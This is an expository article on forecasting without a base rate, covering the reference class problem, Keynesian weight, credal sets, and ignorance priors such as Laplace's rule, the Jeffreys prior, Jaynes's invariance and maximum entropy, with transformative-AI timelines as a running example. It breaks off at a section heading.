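# Imprecise probabilities and ignorance priors in forecasting without a base rate

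## Forecasting when there is no base rate

Imprecise probabilities and ignorance priors are two ways to represent belief about a question when there is little or no evidence. An ignorance prior is a single probability distribution that a forecaster picks by a rule meant to express no information. An imprecise probability is a range, such as 0.1 to 0.6, derived from a set of distributions. The choice between them matters most when no record of similar cases exists, because the forecast then depends mostly on the starting number. For example, forecasters have no such record when they estimate when artificial intelligence will change society as much as the industrial revolution did.

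### Credences, updating and expected value

A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, from 0 to 1. On the orthodox (Bayesian) view, a rational person's credences obey the axioms of probability. An impossibility gets 0 and a certainty gets 1. If two propositions cannot both be true, the credence that either is true equals the sum of the credences in each. So a rational person with credence 0.3 in rain tomorrow has credence 0.7 in no rain.

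These axioms only govern how credences fit together at one moment. Learning needs a further rule, conditionalisation. After learning E, and nothing else, a person's new credence in X should be the old credence in X and E together, divided by the old credence in E:

p(X | E) = p(X and E) / p(E)

A forecaster has credence 0.3 that talks between two governments will produce a treaty this year. This is her prior, the credence she holds before receiving a given piece of evidence. She then learns that both leaders have cleared the same week in December. She thinks there was a 0.8 chance of this if a treaty is coming and a 0.2 chance if it isn't. Before learning this, she therefore had credence 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 that the leaders would clear the same week and a treaty would follow, and 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 that they would clear the same week and no treaty would follow. Her total credence that they would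 clear the same week was 0.38, so her new credence in a treaty is 0.24 / 0.38, or about 0.63.

The standard theory bases decisions on expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its credence. Suppose a haulage firm can spend €40,000 now on new depots that will bring in €100,000 if a treaty opens the border and nothing otherwise. The firm gains €60,000 with a treaty and loses €40,000 without one. The expected value is a loss of €10,000 at credence 0.3, zero at 0.4, and a gain of about €23,000 at 0.63.

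### Where the first number comes from

The axioms don't determine the 0.3. A forecaster would normally take it from a base rate, which is how often the outcome occurred in a reference class of past cases she treats as similar to the current one. If 30 of the last 100 comparable talks ended in a treaty, she starts at 0.3. Risk analysts routinely do this. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) gives the annual risk of death in the United States as 1 in 3.5 million from a terrorist attack, based on the years 1970 to 2007, and 1 in 8 million from a flood.

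The difficulty is deciding which past cases are "comparable". The same talks might be talks between neighbouring states, of which (say) 30% succeed, talks with a United Nations mediator, of which 50% succeed, and talks in an election year, of which 15% succeed. This is the reference class problem: one event belongs to many classes with different rates, and the counts don't determine which rate to use. More data would make each percentage more exact but wouldn't show which one to choose.

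The choice of prior still matters after evidence arrives. Given the same news about the cleared week, a forecaster who started at 0.15 ends at 0.41, while one who started at 0.5 ends at 0.80. For the haulage firm, the bet barely breaks even at 0.41 and is very good at 0.80.

Narrowing the reference class to fit the case more closely leaves fewer past cases from which to estimate a rate. If the class includes only talks between neighbouring states, with a UN mediator, in an election year, there may have been only two, and a rate from two cases is very unreliable. The narrowest class contains only the event being forecast, so it provides no rate until the outcome is known.

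The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007) that treating probabilities as credences rather than frequencies does not remove the reference class problem. In his view, every interpretation of probability with enough content to guide inference faces some version of the problem, and those that avoid it leave credences nearly unconstrained. Hájek thinks that if probability is always relative to a condition, there is no puzzle about an event having several probabilities at once. The forecaster still has to decide which one to act on. Devanesan makes a similar point about medicine in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023), arguing that a doctor who calls a patient's risk a credence must still decide which objective considerations should shape it.

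Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale in Machine Learning*, distinguish estimating one individual probability from making a large number of predictions together. They argue that statistical tools can reduce the reference class problem for many predictions but cannot solve it for a single one. A bank with a million loans can check its forecasts against outcomes in many groups of loans, while a forecaster with one treaty, or one industrial revolution, has no such check.

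### Three ways to lack a base rate

"There is no base rate" can mean several things, and they leave a forecaster in quite different positions.

Sometimes, as with the treaty, the forecaster has plenty of data, but rival reference classes give different answers. Mellers and colleagues trained volunteers in their Good Judgment Project, which won a forecasting tournament run for US intelligence agencies, to look at several reference classes before turning to the details of the case. This is sensible advice, but it doesn't settle how much weight each class should get.

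When an agreed reference class has no recorded successes, the raw frequency, successes divided by attempts, is zero whether people have tried three times or three thousand. That can't be right as a credence. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, gives the opposite example, in which someone who has seen the sun rise three times, and knows nothing else, would by raw frequency be certain of a fourth sunrise. A forecaster therefore needs some belief about the unknown rate before the counting starts.

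Sometimes the event seems unlike anything on record. Mellers and colleagues mention a cyberattack that leaves the United States completely defenceless. Some writers doubt that a probability for such an event means anything. Others reply that every event is unique under some description, so whether it counts as unique depends on how one draws the reference class. The reply seems correct, since a forecaster can always find some class, but if the cases in that class don't resemble the event, there is no reason to trust their rate.

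The tournament gives some evidence against the gloomier view. The project's combined forecasts on one-off geopolitical questions favored the correct outcome about 86% of the time. But a typical question was whether Bashar al-Assad would lose the Syrian presidency by the end of 2016, and presidents lose office fairly often. The result is therefore good evidence about forecasting unique events that closely resemble other events, but much weaker evidence about forecasting those that don't.

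### Transformative AI fits all three descriptions

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) and transformative AI are easy to confuse. Davidson's report defines AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost than hiring the human. Transformative AI is AI that brings about a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation that also published Davidson's report, set out this second term in 2016 in *Some background on our views regarding advanced artificial intelligence*.

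AGI is thus defined by ability and cost, while transformative AI is defined by its effect. A system that could only do science would be transformative without being AGI if it sped up technology as the industrial revolution did. Open Philanthropy also gave a more concrete test, which AI can pass in any of several ways. One way is to do the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, unaided and at a similar cost.

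In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser reports that most people who encounter the definition underestimate the scale it describes, probably because "fourth industrial revolution" usually refers to something far smaller. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) notes that AI was already changing businesses and making widespread surveillance possible, but that these effects fell far short of the definition.

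AGI could belong to several reference classes, which give different base rates. Davidson treats it as a technology that a serious scientific field is explicitly trying to build, and estimates the chance of success in the first year of effort at between 1 in 3,000 and 1 in 50. The low figure implies roughly a 3% chance of success within a century, and the high one an even chance within fifty years. If AGI is more like a famous mathematical conjecture, the figure is about 1 in 170 a year. Davidson calls all of these arguments fairly weak.

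When Davidson wrote, AGI, described as the goal of AI research, belonged to a class with no successes. The field began at Dartmouth in 1956 and had not produced AGI by the end of 2020. People dispute whether it has done so since. After OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said much the same. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither gave a definition or a test. Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, observes that the term's meaning has slipped since it spread beyond technical papers. Davidson's definition is demanding because it includes "any human" and a limit on cost. Huang could therefore be right in another sense of the term while Davidson's count stays at zero, so a forecaster has to fix the definition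 before counting successes.

Finally, one can describe transformative AI as unprecedented. Davidson allows that history may contain no development with an impact comparable to AGI's. Open Philanthropy argues that it would be a mistake to dismiss transformative AI as unprecedented, because there have been two such transitions in about 10,000 years, one of them in the last 300. Even if that is right, the rate is very uncertain because it depends on the period counted. Two transitions in 10,000 years is 1 in 5,000 a year, or 0.4% over two decades, while one in 300 years gives more than 6%.

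Open Philanthropy's own forecast in 2016 was higher than either, and was based mainly on long conversations with AI researchers about the remaining technical obstacles. It gave two lower bounds on the probability of transformative AI within 20 years, 10% with "moderate robustness" and 1% with "high robustness". Robustness here meant how well the writer expected each bound to survive further investigation.

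### How much evidence, and which way it leans

In *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), the economist John Maynard Keynes drew the distinction behind that forecast. He separated the balance of the evidence, which is how far it favours one side over the other, from its weight, which is how much relevant evidence there is. New evidence always adds weight, whether it raises or lowers the probability.

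A gambler has examined one coin, watched thousands of its tosses, and knows it is fair. She knows only that a second coin's chance of heads is 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4, and she gives each possibility a credence of 1/3. Her credence that the next toss lands heads is 0.5 for both coins, so the balance of her evidence is the same, but its weight is much greater for the first coin.

The difference appears if each coin lands heads three times in a row. Her credence that the fair coin will land heads on the next toss stays at 0.5. Her credence in heads for the other coin rises to about 0.68, because conditionalisation moves most of her credence onto the 3/4 possibility. Her credence about the fair coin is more *resilient*, meaning that she expects further evidence to move it less.

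Weight is still hard to define. Keynes denied that a well-supported probability is "more likely to be right" than a thinly supported one, since each can correctly state what its own evidence supports. More weight doesn't always narrow the spread of possibilities, either. Someone who thinks a quantity lies between 5 and 9, most probably near 5, may then learn that it must be 5, 8 or 9. They know more than before, but their estimate is more spread out. Often two bodies of evidence can't be ranked by weight unless one contains the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) also explains that evidence can be evenly balanced either because there is hardly any of it or because there is a lot of it in conflict.

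Keynes was also unsure whether weight mattered much in practice. It seems plausible that one should consider it before acting, but he struggled to think of a clear example, apart from the advice to find out more when that is easy. Much of the later dispute is about whether his doubt was justified.

### One distribution or many

One way to forecast without a base rate is to choose a single probability distribution carefully and then conditionalise as usual. The choice might follow a rule, such as the principle of indifference, which gives equal credence to possibilities that one has no reason to tell apart. It might instead come from judgment about imperfect reference classes, as in Davidson's report. People who take this view can still accept that evidence has weight, which is reflected in how the credence would change with new evidence, as in the coin example.

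The other answer is that the gambler should have used a set of distributions (a credal set) for the second coin instead of a single probability of 0.5. The set would contain one distribution for each possible bias, so her credence in heads would range from 0.25 to 0.75. Her credence for the fair coin would stay at 0.5. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares a credal set to a committee whose members each hold precise opinions and collectively represent one person's beliefs.

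Both camps agree that exact credences are an idealisation, but they disagree about why. Defenders of a single distribution think people lack exact credences because they have limited computing power and limited insight into their own minds. Defenders of sets of distributions think that even someone without these limits should sometimes have no exact credence, because the evidence doesn't support one.

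With a single prior of 0.3, the haulage firm rejects the depots at first, then builds them after the news from the two leaders. If it instead uses every prior from 0.15 to 0.5, its expected result before the news ranges from a loss of €25,000 to a gain of €10,000, so the calculation alone does not settle whether to build. After the news, its probabilities range from 0.41 to 0.80, all above the break-even point of 0.4, so the firm builds.

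## Rules for choosing a single ignorance prior

A forecaster who wants a single distribution but has no usable base rate needs another way to choose one. Since the eighteenth century, mathematicians, physicists and philosophers have proposed rules that don't depend on personal hunches. These rules often give different distributions, mainly because each is based on a different idea of what "no information" means.

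### Equal credence for every possibility

Under the principle of indifference, the oldest of these rules, having no information means having no reason to tell the possibilities apart. Each of n possibilities then gets a credence of 1/n, so each face of a die gets 1/6. Keynes gave the principle its present name in 1921 and immediately warned that it could lead to contradictions.

The trouble is that people can usually divide the possibilities in more than one way. *Ignorance and Indifference* (Norton 2008) retells one of Keynes's examples, in which a man comes from France, Ireland or Great Britain, and we have no idea which. Treating these as three possibilities gives France a credence of 1/3. But Ireland and Great Britain together make up the British Isles, and we also have no reason to favour the British Isles over France. Treating those as two possibilities gives France a credence of 1/2.

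The haulage firm from the previous section has the same problem. It should build its depots if its credence in a treaty is above 0.4. If it divides the future into "treaty" and "no treaty", the principle gives a treaty 1/2, so the firm builds. If it divides the future into "treaty", "talks collapse" and "talks drag on into next year", the principle gives a treaty 1/3, so the firm doesn't build.

Always using the finest division doesn't reliably fix this. In *Problems for Probability*, Norton gives the example of two coins in a display. Someone could list three possibilities (no heads, one head, two heads) and give each 1/3. Anyone who has studied coin tossing will want to split "one head" according to which coin shows heads, giving four possibilities with 1/4 each. Those probabilities are right for fairly tossed coins, because the tossing makes the four cases equally likely. But a collector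 who arranged the coins would probably want to show one of each side.

Some questions also have no finest division. The colour of a book one hasn't seen could be anywhere on a continuous spectrum. Equal credence for equal ranges of wavelength makes 400 to 500 nanometres as likely as 600 to 700. Physicists can also describe the same light by its frequency, and then the 400 to 500 band is 150 terahertz wide while the 600 to 700 band is only about 70. Equal credence for equal ranges of frequency therefore makes the first band more than twice as likely as the second.

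### Laplace's rule of succession

Many forecasts are about something that either happens or doesn't on each of a series of occasions, with the same unknown chance θ every time. Thomas Bayes, in work published in 1763, and later Pierre-Simon Laplace gave θ a uniform prior, which spreads credence evenly from 0 to 1 so that no value is favoured over any other. In *The Selection of Prior Distributions by Formal Rules*, Kass and Wasserman (1996) report the historian Stephen Stigler's alternative reading, in which Bayes started by assuming that before n trials, every number of successes from 0 to n is equally likely. If that holds for every n, θ must have a uniform prior. The advantage of this version is that it starts from successes, which people can observe, unlike θ.

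The uniform prior leads to a simple formula for the next trial. Imagine dropping a marker ball at random on a line from 0 to 1, and let its position be θ. Each trial is another ball dropped at random on the line, and it counts as a success if it lands to the left of the marker. That happens with chance θ, as required. After n trials there are n + 1 balls on the line, including the marker, and they divide it into n + 2 gaps. The balls all fell in the same random way, so the next one is equally likely to land in any of the gaps. If k of the trials were successes, then k + 1 of the gaps are to the left of the marker. So:

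probability that the next trial succeeds = (k + 1) / (n + 2)

This is Laplace's rule of succession. Calculus gives the same result. For a given θ, a particular record with k successes in n trials has probability θ^k (1 − θ)^(n − k). Averaging this over all values of θ gives k!(n − k)! / (n + 1)!. For the same record followed by one more success, the average is (k + 1)!(n − k)! / (n + 2)!. Conditionalising on the record means dividing the second average by the first, which gives (k + 1)/(n + 2).

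In Davidson's sunrise example, the observer now has credence 4/5 in a fourth sunrise. After ten failures and no successes, the rule gives the next trial a 1/12 chance of success instead of zero, so it appeals to forecasters whose reference class contains no successes. Davidson later adapted it to AGI.

### Virtual successes and failures

The uniform prior belongs to a larger family, the Beta distributions. A Beta prior has two positive parameters, a and b, and its density is proportional to θ^(a − 1) (1 − θ)^(b − 1). The same calculation as before now gives:

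probability that the next trial succeeds = (k + a) / (n + a + b)

The forecaster behaves as if she had already seen *a* "virtual" successes and *b* "virtual" failures. Her starting credence is *a*/(*a* + *b*), and a larger total *a* + *b* makes it more resilient to new evidence. Laplace's rule has one virtual success and one virtual failure. A forecaster with ten of each also starts at 1/2, but ten real failures in a row only bring her down to 1/3, compared with 1/12 under Laplace's rule.

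The British geophysicist Harold Jeffreys proposed a different prior in 1946, because the probabilities that follow from a uniform prior depend on which quantity is given that prior. Suppose one forecaster has a uniform prior on θ, the chance of a success, and another has a uniform prior on θ², the chance of two successes in a row. The first forecaster's credence that θ is below 1/2 is 1/2. The second's is only 1/4, because θ is below 1/2 exactly when θ² is below 1/4.

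Jeffreys's rule makes the prior proportional to the square root of the Fisher information, a measure of how much a trial helps to distinguish a value of θ from its close neighbours. To calculate it for one trial, take the rate at which the logarithm of each outcome's probability changes with θ. This is 1/θ for a success and −1/(1 − θ) for a failure. Then square both rates and average them, weighting each by the probability of its outcome:

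θ × 1/θ² + (1 − θ) × 1/(1 − θ)² = 1 / (θ(1 − θ))

The Jeffreys prior for a success probability θ is proportional to the square root of the Fisher information, θ^(−1/2) (1 − θ)^(−1/2), which makes it a Beta distribution with a = b = 1/2. This is equivalent to starting with half a virtual success and half a virtual failure, so after k successes in n trials, the probability of success on the next trial is (k + 1/2)/(n + 1). A forecaster ends up with the same beliefs whether she applies the rule to θ or θ².

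The Jeffreys prior represents ignorance about a chance θ by giving equal credence to ranges of θ whose endpoints are equally easy to tell apart with data. It takes far fewer trials to distinguish a chance of 0.01 from 0.02 than 0.50 from 0.51, so the Jeffreys prior puts extra credence near 0 and 1. It gives a credence of about 6% that θ is below 0.01, while the uniform prior gives 1%.

The table compares the probability of success on the next trial under each rule.

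| Record so far | Laplace | Jeffreys | Raw frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trials | 0.50 | 0.50 | undefined |
| 3 successes in 3 trials | 0.80 | 0.875 | 1 |
| 0 successes in 10 trials | 0.083 | 0.045 | 0 |
| 0 successes in 100 trials | 0.0098 | 0.0050 | 0 |
| 30 successes in 100 trials | 0.304 | 0.302 | 0.300 |

With 30 successes in 100 trials, the choice of rule hardly matters. With no successes, Jeffreys's estimate for the next trial is about half of Laplace's, however long the record of failures gets. After 100 failures, the chance of at least one success in the next 100 trials is about 50% on Laplace's prior and 29% on Jeffreys's. Kass and Wasserman conclude that it is dangerous to trust any default prior when samples are small, and that Jeffreys's rules are reasonable when samples are large. For a forecaster with no successes, even 100 trials is a small sample, because the choice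 of prior still changes the forecast this much.

The Jeffreys prior also depends on the plan of the experiment. The calculation above assumes a fixed number of trials. If the plan is to continue until the first success, the same rule gives no virtual successes and half a virtual failure. That prior is "improper", meaning its total is infinite instead of 1. Statisticians use improper priors because data can turn them into ordinary distributions. But here that can't happen until the first success, so the prior gives no forecast to someone still waiting for one. It's odd that a plan about when to stop should affect what someone believes about θ before the trials start.

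### Invariance under redescription

The American physicist Edwin Jaynes thought that people had applied indifference to the wrong things. *The Well-Posed Problem* (Jaynes, 1973) proposes being indifferent between problems instead of between events. Two people who know the same things about two problems should assign the same probabilities in both. If the statement of a problem leaves something out, such as the direction the observer is facing, the answer shouldn't depend on it. Having no information then means that redescribing the problem in certain ways doesn't change what one knows.

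Jaynes's main example was a puzzle from the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand. The puzzle is to find the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle. The answer is 1/2 if the chord's distance from the centre is uniformly distributed, 1/3 if the angle at which it meets the circle is, and 1/4 if its midpoint is equally likely to be anywhere in the circle.

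Jaynes imagined tossing long straws onto a circle on the floor. The puzzle doesn't specify the circle's size or exact position, so if it has an answer, that answer must stay the same when the circle shrinks or moves slightly. Uniform angles could hold for at most one size of circle. Uniform midpoints still hold when the circle shrinks but not when it moves. Only a uniform distance from the centre holds in both cases, so Jaynes's answer is 1/2.

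Jaynes and a colleague, Charles Tyler, then tested this by standing and tossing broom straws at a circle five inches across. The lengths of the 128 chords they got closely matched the prediction, because neither could easily aim well enough to favour one position of the circle over another. This is good evidence about people who toss straws without much skill. It is weaker evidence for a general rule about ignorance, because Jaynes agreed that a precise enough machine could produce any pattern of chords.

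In *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference*, Shackel argues that there are exactly two strategies for resolving the paradox. Jaynes tries to show that the question already has a definite answer. Marinoff tries to separate it into several different questions, but Shackel argues that his attempt fails.

### Wine and water

A puzzle from the mathematician Richard von Mises shows how far invariance can go. In Norton's version, a glass contains wine and water, and we know only that the ratio of water to wine is between 1/2 and 2. How likely is it that there is at least as much wine as water?

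There is at least as much wine as water if the ratio of water to wine is 1 or less. This ratio is between 1/2 and 2, a range of length 1.5, and the part from 1/2 to 1 has length 0.5, so a uniform prior on the ratio gives a probability of 1/3. But the ratio of wine to water is also between 1/2 and 2. There is at least as much wine as water if this inverse ratio is 1 or more, and the part from 1 to 2 has length 1, so a uniform prior on the inverse ratio gives 1/1.5, or 2/3.

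Here Jaynes's approach works well. If we swap the words "wine" and "water" in the description of the glass, we get a description of exactly the same possibilities, and we know nothing about wine that we don't also know about water. So the prior for the ratio x should have the same form as the prior for 1/x. A uniform density doesn't have this property, but the density K/x does, where K is 1/ln 4, or about 0.72, to make the total equal 1. The credence that x is between 1/2 and 1 is then:

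K × (ln 1 − ln 1/2) = ln 2 / ln 4 = 1/2

The density K/x gives equal credence to intervals whose endpoints have the same ratio, so the interval from 1/2 to 1 gets as much as the interval from 1 to 2.

The repair depends on the range from 1/2 to 2 being symmetrical, and even then, as Norton points out, K/x is not the only density that respects the symmetry. One can choose any shape for the density between 1 and 2 and then mirror it below 1. The resulting priors all give 1/2 for "at least as much wine as water", but they differ on other questions. For "at least 60% wine", K/x gives about 0.21, a uniform prior on wine's share of the mixture gives 0.20, and other symmetrical priors give anything from 0 to 1/2.

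Von Mises's original ratio lay between 1:1 and 2:1, so swapping the names "wine" and "water" would describe a different mixture. Jaynes discussed a similar version, in which the mixture is at least half wine and the question is whether it is at least three-quarters wine. A uniform prior on wine's share gives 1/2. A uniform prior on the ratio of water to wine, which now lies between 0 and 1, gives 1/3. The density K/x doesn't help because its integral is infinite over a range that extends down to 0. Jaynes admitted to not seeing how to apply the method clearly here, and suggested that the problem might leave so much unspecified that no prior could satisfy every invariance at once.

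Norton gives a small example in which treating rows equally conflicts with treating columns equally. Thirteen squares form a diamond, with rows of 1, 3, 5, 3 and 1 squares and columns of the same lengths. Someone has picked a square, and we don't know how. We have no reason to favour any row, so each of the five should get 1/5. The top and bottom squares are each a whole row, so each gets 1/5. But both are in the middle column, which must then get at least 2/5, although we have no reason to favour any column either. We could give each square 1/13 and ignore the rows and columns, but then we are again choosing a division.

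Jaynes also applied invariance to unknown lengths of time, which matters for forecasting how long a wait will be. A forecaster who knows nothing about how long a process takes should have the same form of prior whether she measures it in minutes or seconds. Only a density proportional to 1/t has this property. Norton objects that this symmetry is weaker than the one between wine and water, because the forecaster knows that the number of seconds is 60 times the number of minutes and so can tell the two descriptions apart. It is plausible that this difference shouldn't matter, but that is an extra judgment that doesn't follow from her ignorance.

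### Maximum entropy

Forecasters often know something, such as an average, without knowing enough to fix a distribution. Jaynes's principle of maximum entropy, from 1957, covers this case. The entropy of a distribution over finitely many possibilities is a measure of its uncertainty:

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + pₙ log pₙ)

The maximum entropy principle is to choose the distribution with the highest entropy among those that fit what one knows. Having no information here means knowing nothing beyond those constraints. With natural logarithms, a coin with a 0.5 chance of heads has entropy 0.69, and a coin with a 0.9 chance has entropy 0.33.

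With no constraints, the maximum entropy rule gives the uniform distribution, as the principle of indifference does. If a forecaster knows only that one of four outcomes has probability 0.1, the other three get 0.3 each. If she knows only that it rains after 70 to 80% of days like today, her credence in rain should be 0.7, the permitted value closest to 1/2. Scientists have used the rule very successfully in fields such as image processing.

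Maximum entropy still depends on how one divides the possibilities. Kass and Wasserman report an example from the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld. An observer looking at a die on a table sees its top face and one or two sides. She records the top number and whether the spots on the visible sides add up to less than, the same as or more than that number. That makes 14 possible results. If each gets 1/14, the six top numbers can't all get 1/6.

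Seidenfeld also argued that maximum entropy can conflict with conditionalisation. Suppose we know that the expected score of a die is 3.5. The distribution with the highest entropy gives each face 1/6. Then we learn that the die has landed on an odd number. Conditionalisation gives 1/3 each to 1, 3 and 5. But if we keep the expected score at 3.5, add "the number is odd" as a second constraint and maximise entropy again, we get about 0.22 for 1, 0.32 for 3 and 0.47 for 5.

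Williamson (2009), in *Objective Bayesianism, Bayesian conditionalisation and voluntarism*, defends maximum entropy against this example. He is an objective Bayesian, so he holds that a person's evidence leaves little or no choice about what her credences should be. Conditionalising on the odd result lowers the expected score from 3.5 to 3. If the 3.5 figure still constrains our beliefs after the throw, conditionalisation must be wrong because it violates that constraint. If it doesn't, we should drop the constraint, and the conflict may disappear. This seems a fair answer, because 3.5 is most naturally a fact about the die over many throws, which no longer limits our beliefs about one throw once we know that it came up odd. Without the constraint, maximum entropy gives each odd number a probability of 1/3, as conditionalisation does. But maximum entropy doesn't determine which constraints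 to drop, so the forecaster has to use judgment.

Abner Shimony and Kenneth Friedman identified a more general conflict in the 1970s. Suppose an experiment has outcomes 1, 2 and 3, and we will later learn the average outcome. Before we learn it, maximum entropy gives each outcome 1/3. Afterwards, it still gives outcome 2 a probability of 1/3 if the average is 2, but less than 1/3 if the average is anything else. Someone who conditionalises can't expect her credence to fall in this way, because her present credence must equal the average of her possible future credences, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. Maximum entropy and conditionalisation therefore agree only if we were already certain that the average would be 2.

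Williamson accepts that the methods conflict and takes this as a reason to give up conditionalisation. On this view, a person should recalculate her credences from her total evidence each time it changes. The usual objection is that maximum entropy makes it impossible to learn from experience. If we have no constraints on the colours of 101 ravens, every sequence of colours is equally likely, so even after 100 black ravens the conditional probability that the next is black is 1/2. Laplace's rule gives 101/102. Williamson replies that seeing 100 black ravens adds a constraint that the credence in the next one being black should be close to 1. This gives a sensible answer, but the learning comes mostly from the new constraint rather than from the entropy rule, and Williamson leaves the constraint's exact form to statistical inference.

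If someone announces in advance that she will update by a rule other than conditionalisation, a bookmaker can also offer her a series of bets that she will accept and that will lose her money whatever happens. Williamson doesn't dispute this, but argues that in some situations a bookmaker could do the same to anyone who changes her credences at all, so being open to such losses can't be a good test of an updating rule.

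### Partitions by judgment, priors by convention

Objective Bayesians have two broader replies to these paradoxes. The first is that a real problem usually makes clear how to divide the possibilities. Kass and Wasserman think the paradoxes matter little in practice, because scientists use their judgment to choose a sensible level of detail for the problem. They also mention the suggestion that a decision can determine which possibilities matter. The second reply, in Williamson (2023), *Where do we stand on maximal entropy?*, is that the basic possibilities are the ones a person's language can express. On this account, languages contain some implicit evidence about the world because they develop to help people reason about it efficiently.

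Norton concludes from the paradoxes that complete ignorance isn't a probability distribution, and he finds it far-fetched that one description should be special. Even if there were a reason to prefer one, anyone who didn't know the reason would still face the paradox. Choosing the division to suit the decision doesn't work well either. Someone who bets separately on whether an unseen book is red, black or blue would have a credence of 1/2 in each, which adds up to 3/2. The idea that one description is special is most convincing when people know a lot about how the outcomes arise, as with dice. But then their prior expresses that knowledge, so calling it an ignorance prior is misleading.

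The other reply is that these priors are conventions, not descriptions of ignorance. Jeffreys moved towards this view. In 1931 he wrote that a proposition has only one probability on given data, and that anyone who assigns a different one is "simply wrong". By 1955 he thought that there might be many equally good methods, and that scientists could choose among them by international agreement, as they do with units of measurement. In 1996, Kass and Wasserman found that most statisticians had come to a similar view, and compared such a prior to the default setting in a computer program. *Reference Analysis* likewise treats the priors as standards for scientific communication, and does not claim that they match any scientist's own beliefs. It compares them to a jury whose members have no connection to the case, so that the testimony outweighs whatever they thought beforehand.

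Treating the choice of prior as a convention, like a choice of units, is reasonable when there is plenty of evidence. A forecaster without a base rate has very little, so her forecast mostly reflects the convention. The comparison with units also fails for her. Converting metres to feet doesn't change the length of a table, but switching from Laplace's prior to Jeffreys's after a long run of failures roughly halves the probability she gives to success on the next trial.

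## The objection that a precise prior misstates neutrality

Norton blames the paradoxes of indifference on the assumption that a state of belief has to be a probability distribution, whereas most writers take them to count against the principle of indifference. He keeps the principle, drops the assumption, and works out what complete ignorance would look like without it.

### Norton's argument from ignorance

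Norton starts from the principle of indifference, which he bases on the idea that beliefs need reasons. The equal degrees of belief it assigns don't have to be numbers. He assumes only that people can compare degrees, and that a proposition never gets a higher degree than something that follows from it. For example, "she is in Paris" can't get a higher degree than "she is in France".

The next premise is that complete ignorance remains when we merge some of the possibilities in a list (coarsening) or split them (refining). In Keynes's example, France, Ireland and Great Britain all get the same degree of belief, which Norton calls I. If we merge Ireland and Great Britain into the British Isles, a completely ignorant person still has no reason to favour either option, so France and the British Isles get the same degree. France is the same proposition as before and still has degree I, so the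 British Isles must also have degree I, which is no more than Ireland has alone.

Norton reaches the same result in a second way, using a premise about negation. A coded message is due to arrive about land and sea. In one code book, code 6 means "sea", and in another it means "not sea". Someone who knows nothing about the subject learns that the sender is using the second book. This gives her no reason to change how strongly she believes the message with code 6, so she must believe "sea" and "not sea" to the same degree. The same goes for every other message that could be either true or false. Combined with the rule about what follows from what, this gives a chain:

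land and sea ≤ sea = not sea ≤ not both = land and sea

The chain begins and ends with the same proposition, so everything in it must have the same degree. Similar chains link all the other messages.

Probabilities can't behave like this because they are additive: the probability that one of two incompatible propositions is true is the sum of their probabilities. If "sea" and "not sea" are equal, each gets 1/2. She is just as ignorant about "land and sea", so it must get 1/2 too. That leaves 0 for "sea without land", although she is equally ignorant about that. Giving every proposition 0 doesn't work either, because the probabilities of a complete list of incompatible propositions must add up to 1, and conditionalisation can never raise a probability from 0.

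This is why Norton denies that a probability distribution can represent complete ignorance. He instead assigns the single value I to every proposition that could be true or false, and reserves certainty and total disbelief for logical truths and contradictions. He thinks what statisticians call "ignorance priors" express partial ignorance at best. The reasoning is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise or argue that the premises don't describe a real forecaster.

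### Whether anyone is that ignorant

Jaynes thought that "complete initial ignorance" was too vague to define a mathematical problem. Norton calls this circular, since Jaynes rules out complete ignorance because his own method can't handle it. Norton's criticism seems right, but it doesn't show that anyone is ever in that state. The examples in Norton's later book chapter, *Why Not Bayes*, are physical systems whose laws allow several futures without giving a probability to any of them, and few forecasts are about such systems.

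A forecaster nearly always knows too much to be in Norton's state of complete ignorance. On his account, someone completely ignorant about a treaty would believe "a treaty in June" and "a treaty this year" to the same degree. Anyone who knows that June is only part of the year should be more confident of the second.

Filomeno's *Suspension of judgment, non-additivity, and additivity of possibilities* develops this into a principled limit on Norton's argument. Indiana Jones faces ten chests and knows only that one of them contains treasure. This is "classical" ignorance, in which a person knows the possibilities but has no evidence about which is the case. In total ignorance, they wouldn't know the possibilities either. Filomeno argues that in classical ignorance one should be more confident in a larger group of possibilities, so if one path leads to two chests and another to eight, Jones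 should take the second. The premise about coarsening then fails, because merging chests into a bigger group raises one's confidence. Filomeno doesn't think this justifies a credence of 0.1 in each chest, because knowing which group deserves more confidence doesn't determine how much more it deserves.

Filomeno's rule is hard to dispute when one group contains the other, since an extra chest can't make a group worse. It is weaker when the groups don't overlap, because it then depends on chests being the right things to count. If each of the two chests on the first path has twenty drawers and the other eight have one each, counting drawers favours the first path. Norton answers objections of this kind by assuming less knowledge, since someone who doesn't know which list of possibilities is the most basic is totally ignorant again.

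Ignorance about a single quantity is enough to raise the objection. In an argument described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Jake Chandler says that suspending judgement about a quantity involves treating ranges of equal size alike and also suspending judgement about any other quantity that describes the same thing. No single distribution can meet both conditions if one quantity is the inverse of the other, as in the wine and water puzzle. In climate models, the time that ice stays in a cloud and the speed at which it falls are such a pair, so modellers have no neutral single prior for that part of the model, even though they know a great deal of physics.

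The reply that nobody is totally ignorant answers Norton's most general conclusion, because ordinary forecasters aren't in the state he describes. But it doesn't show that a single prior can be neutral about one unknown quantity.

### White's defence of evidential symmetry

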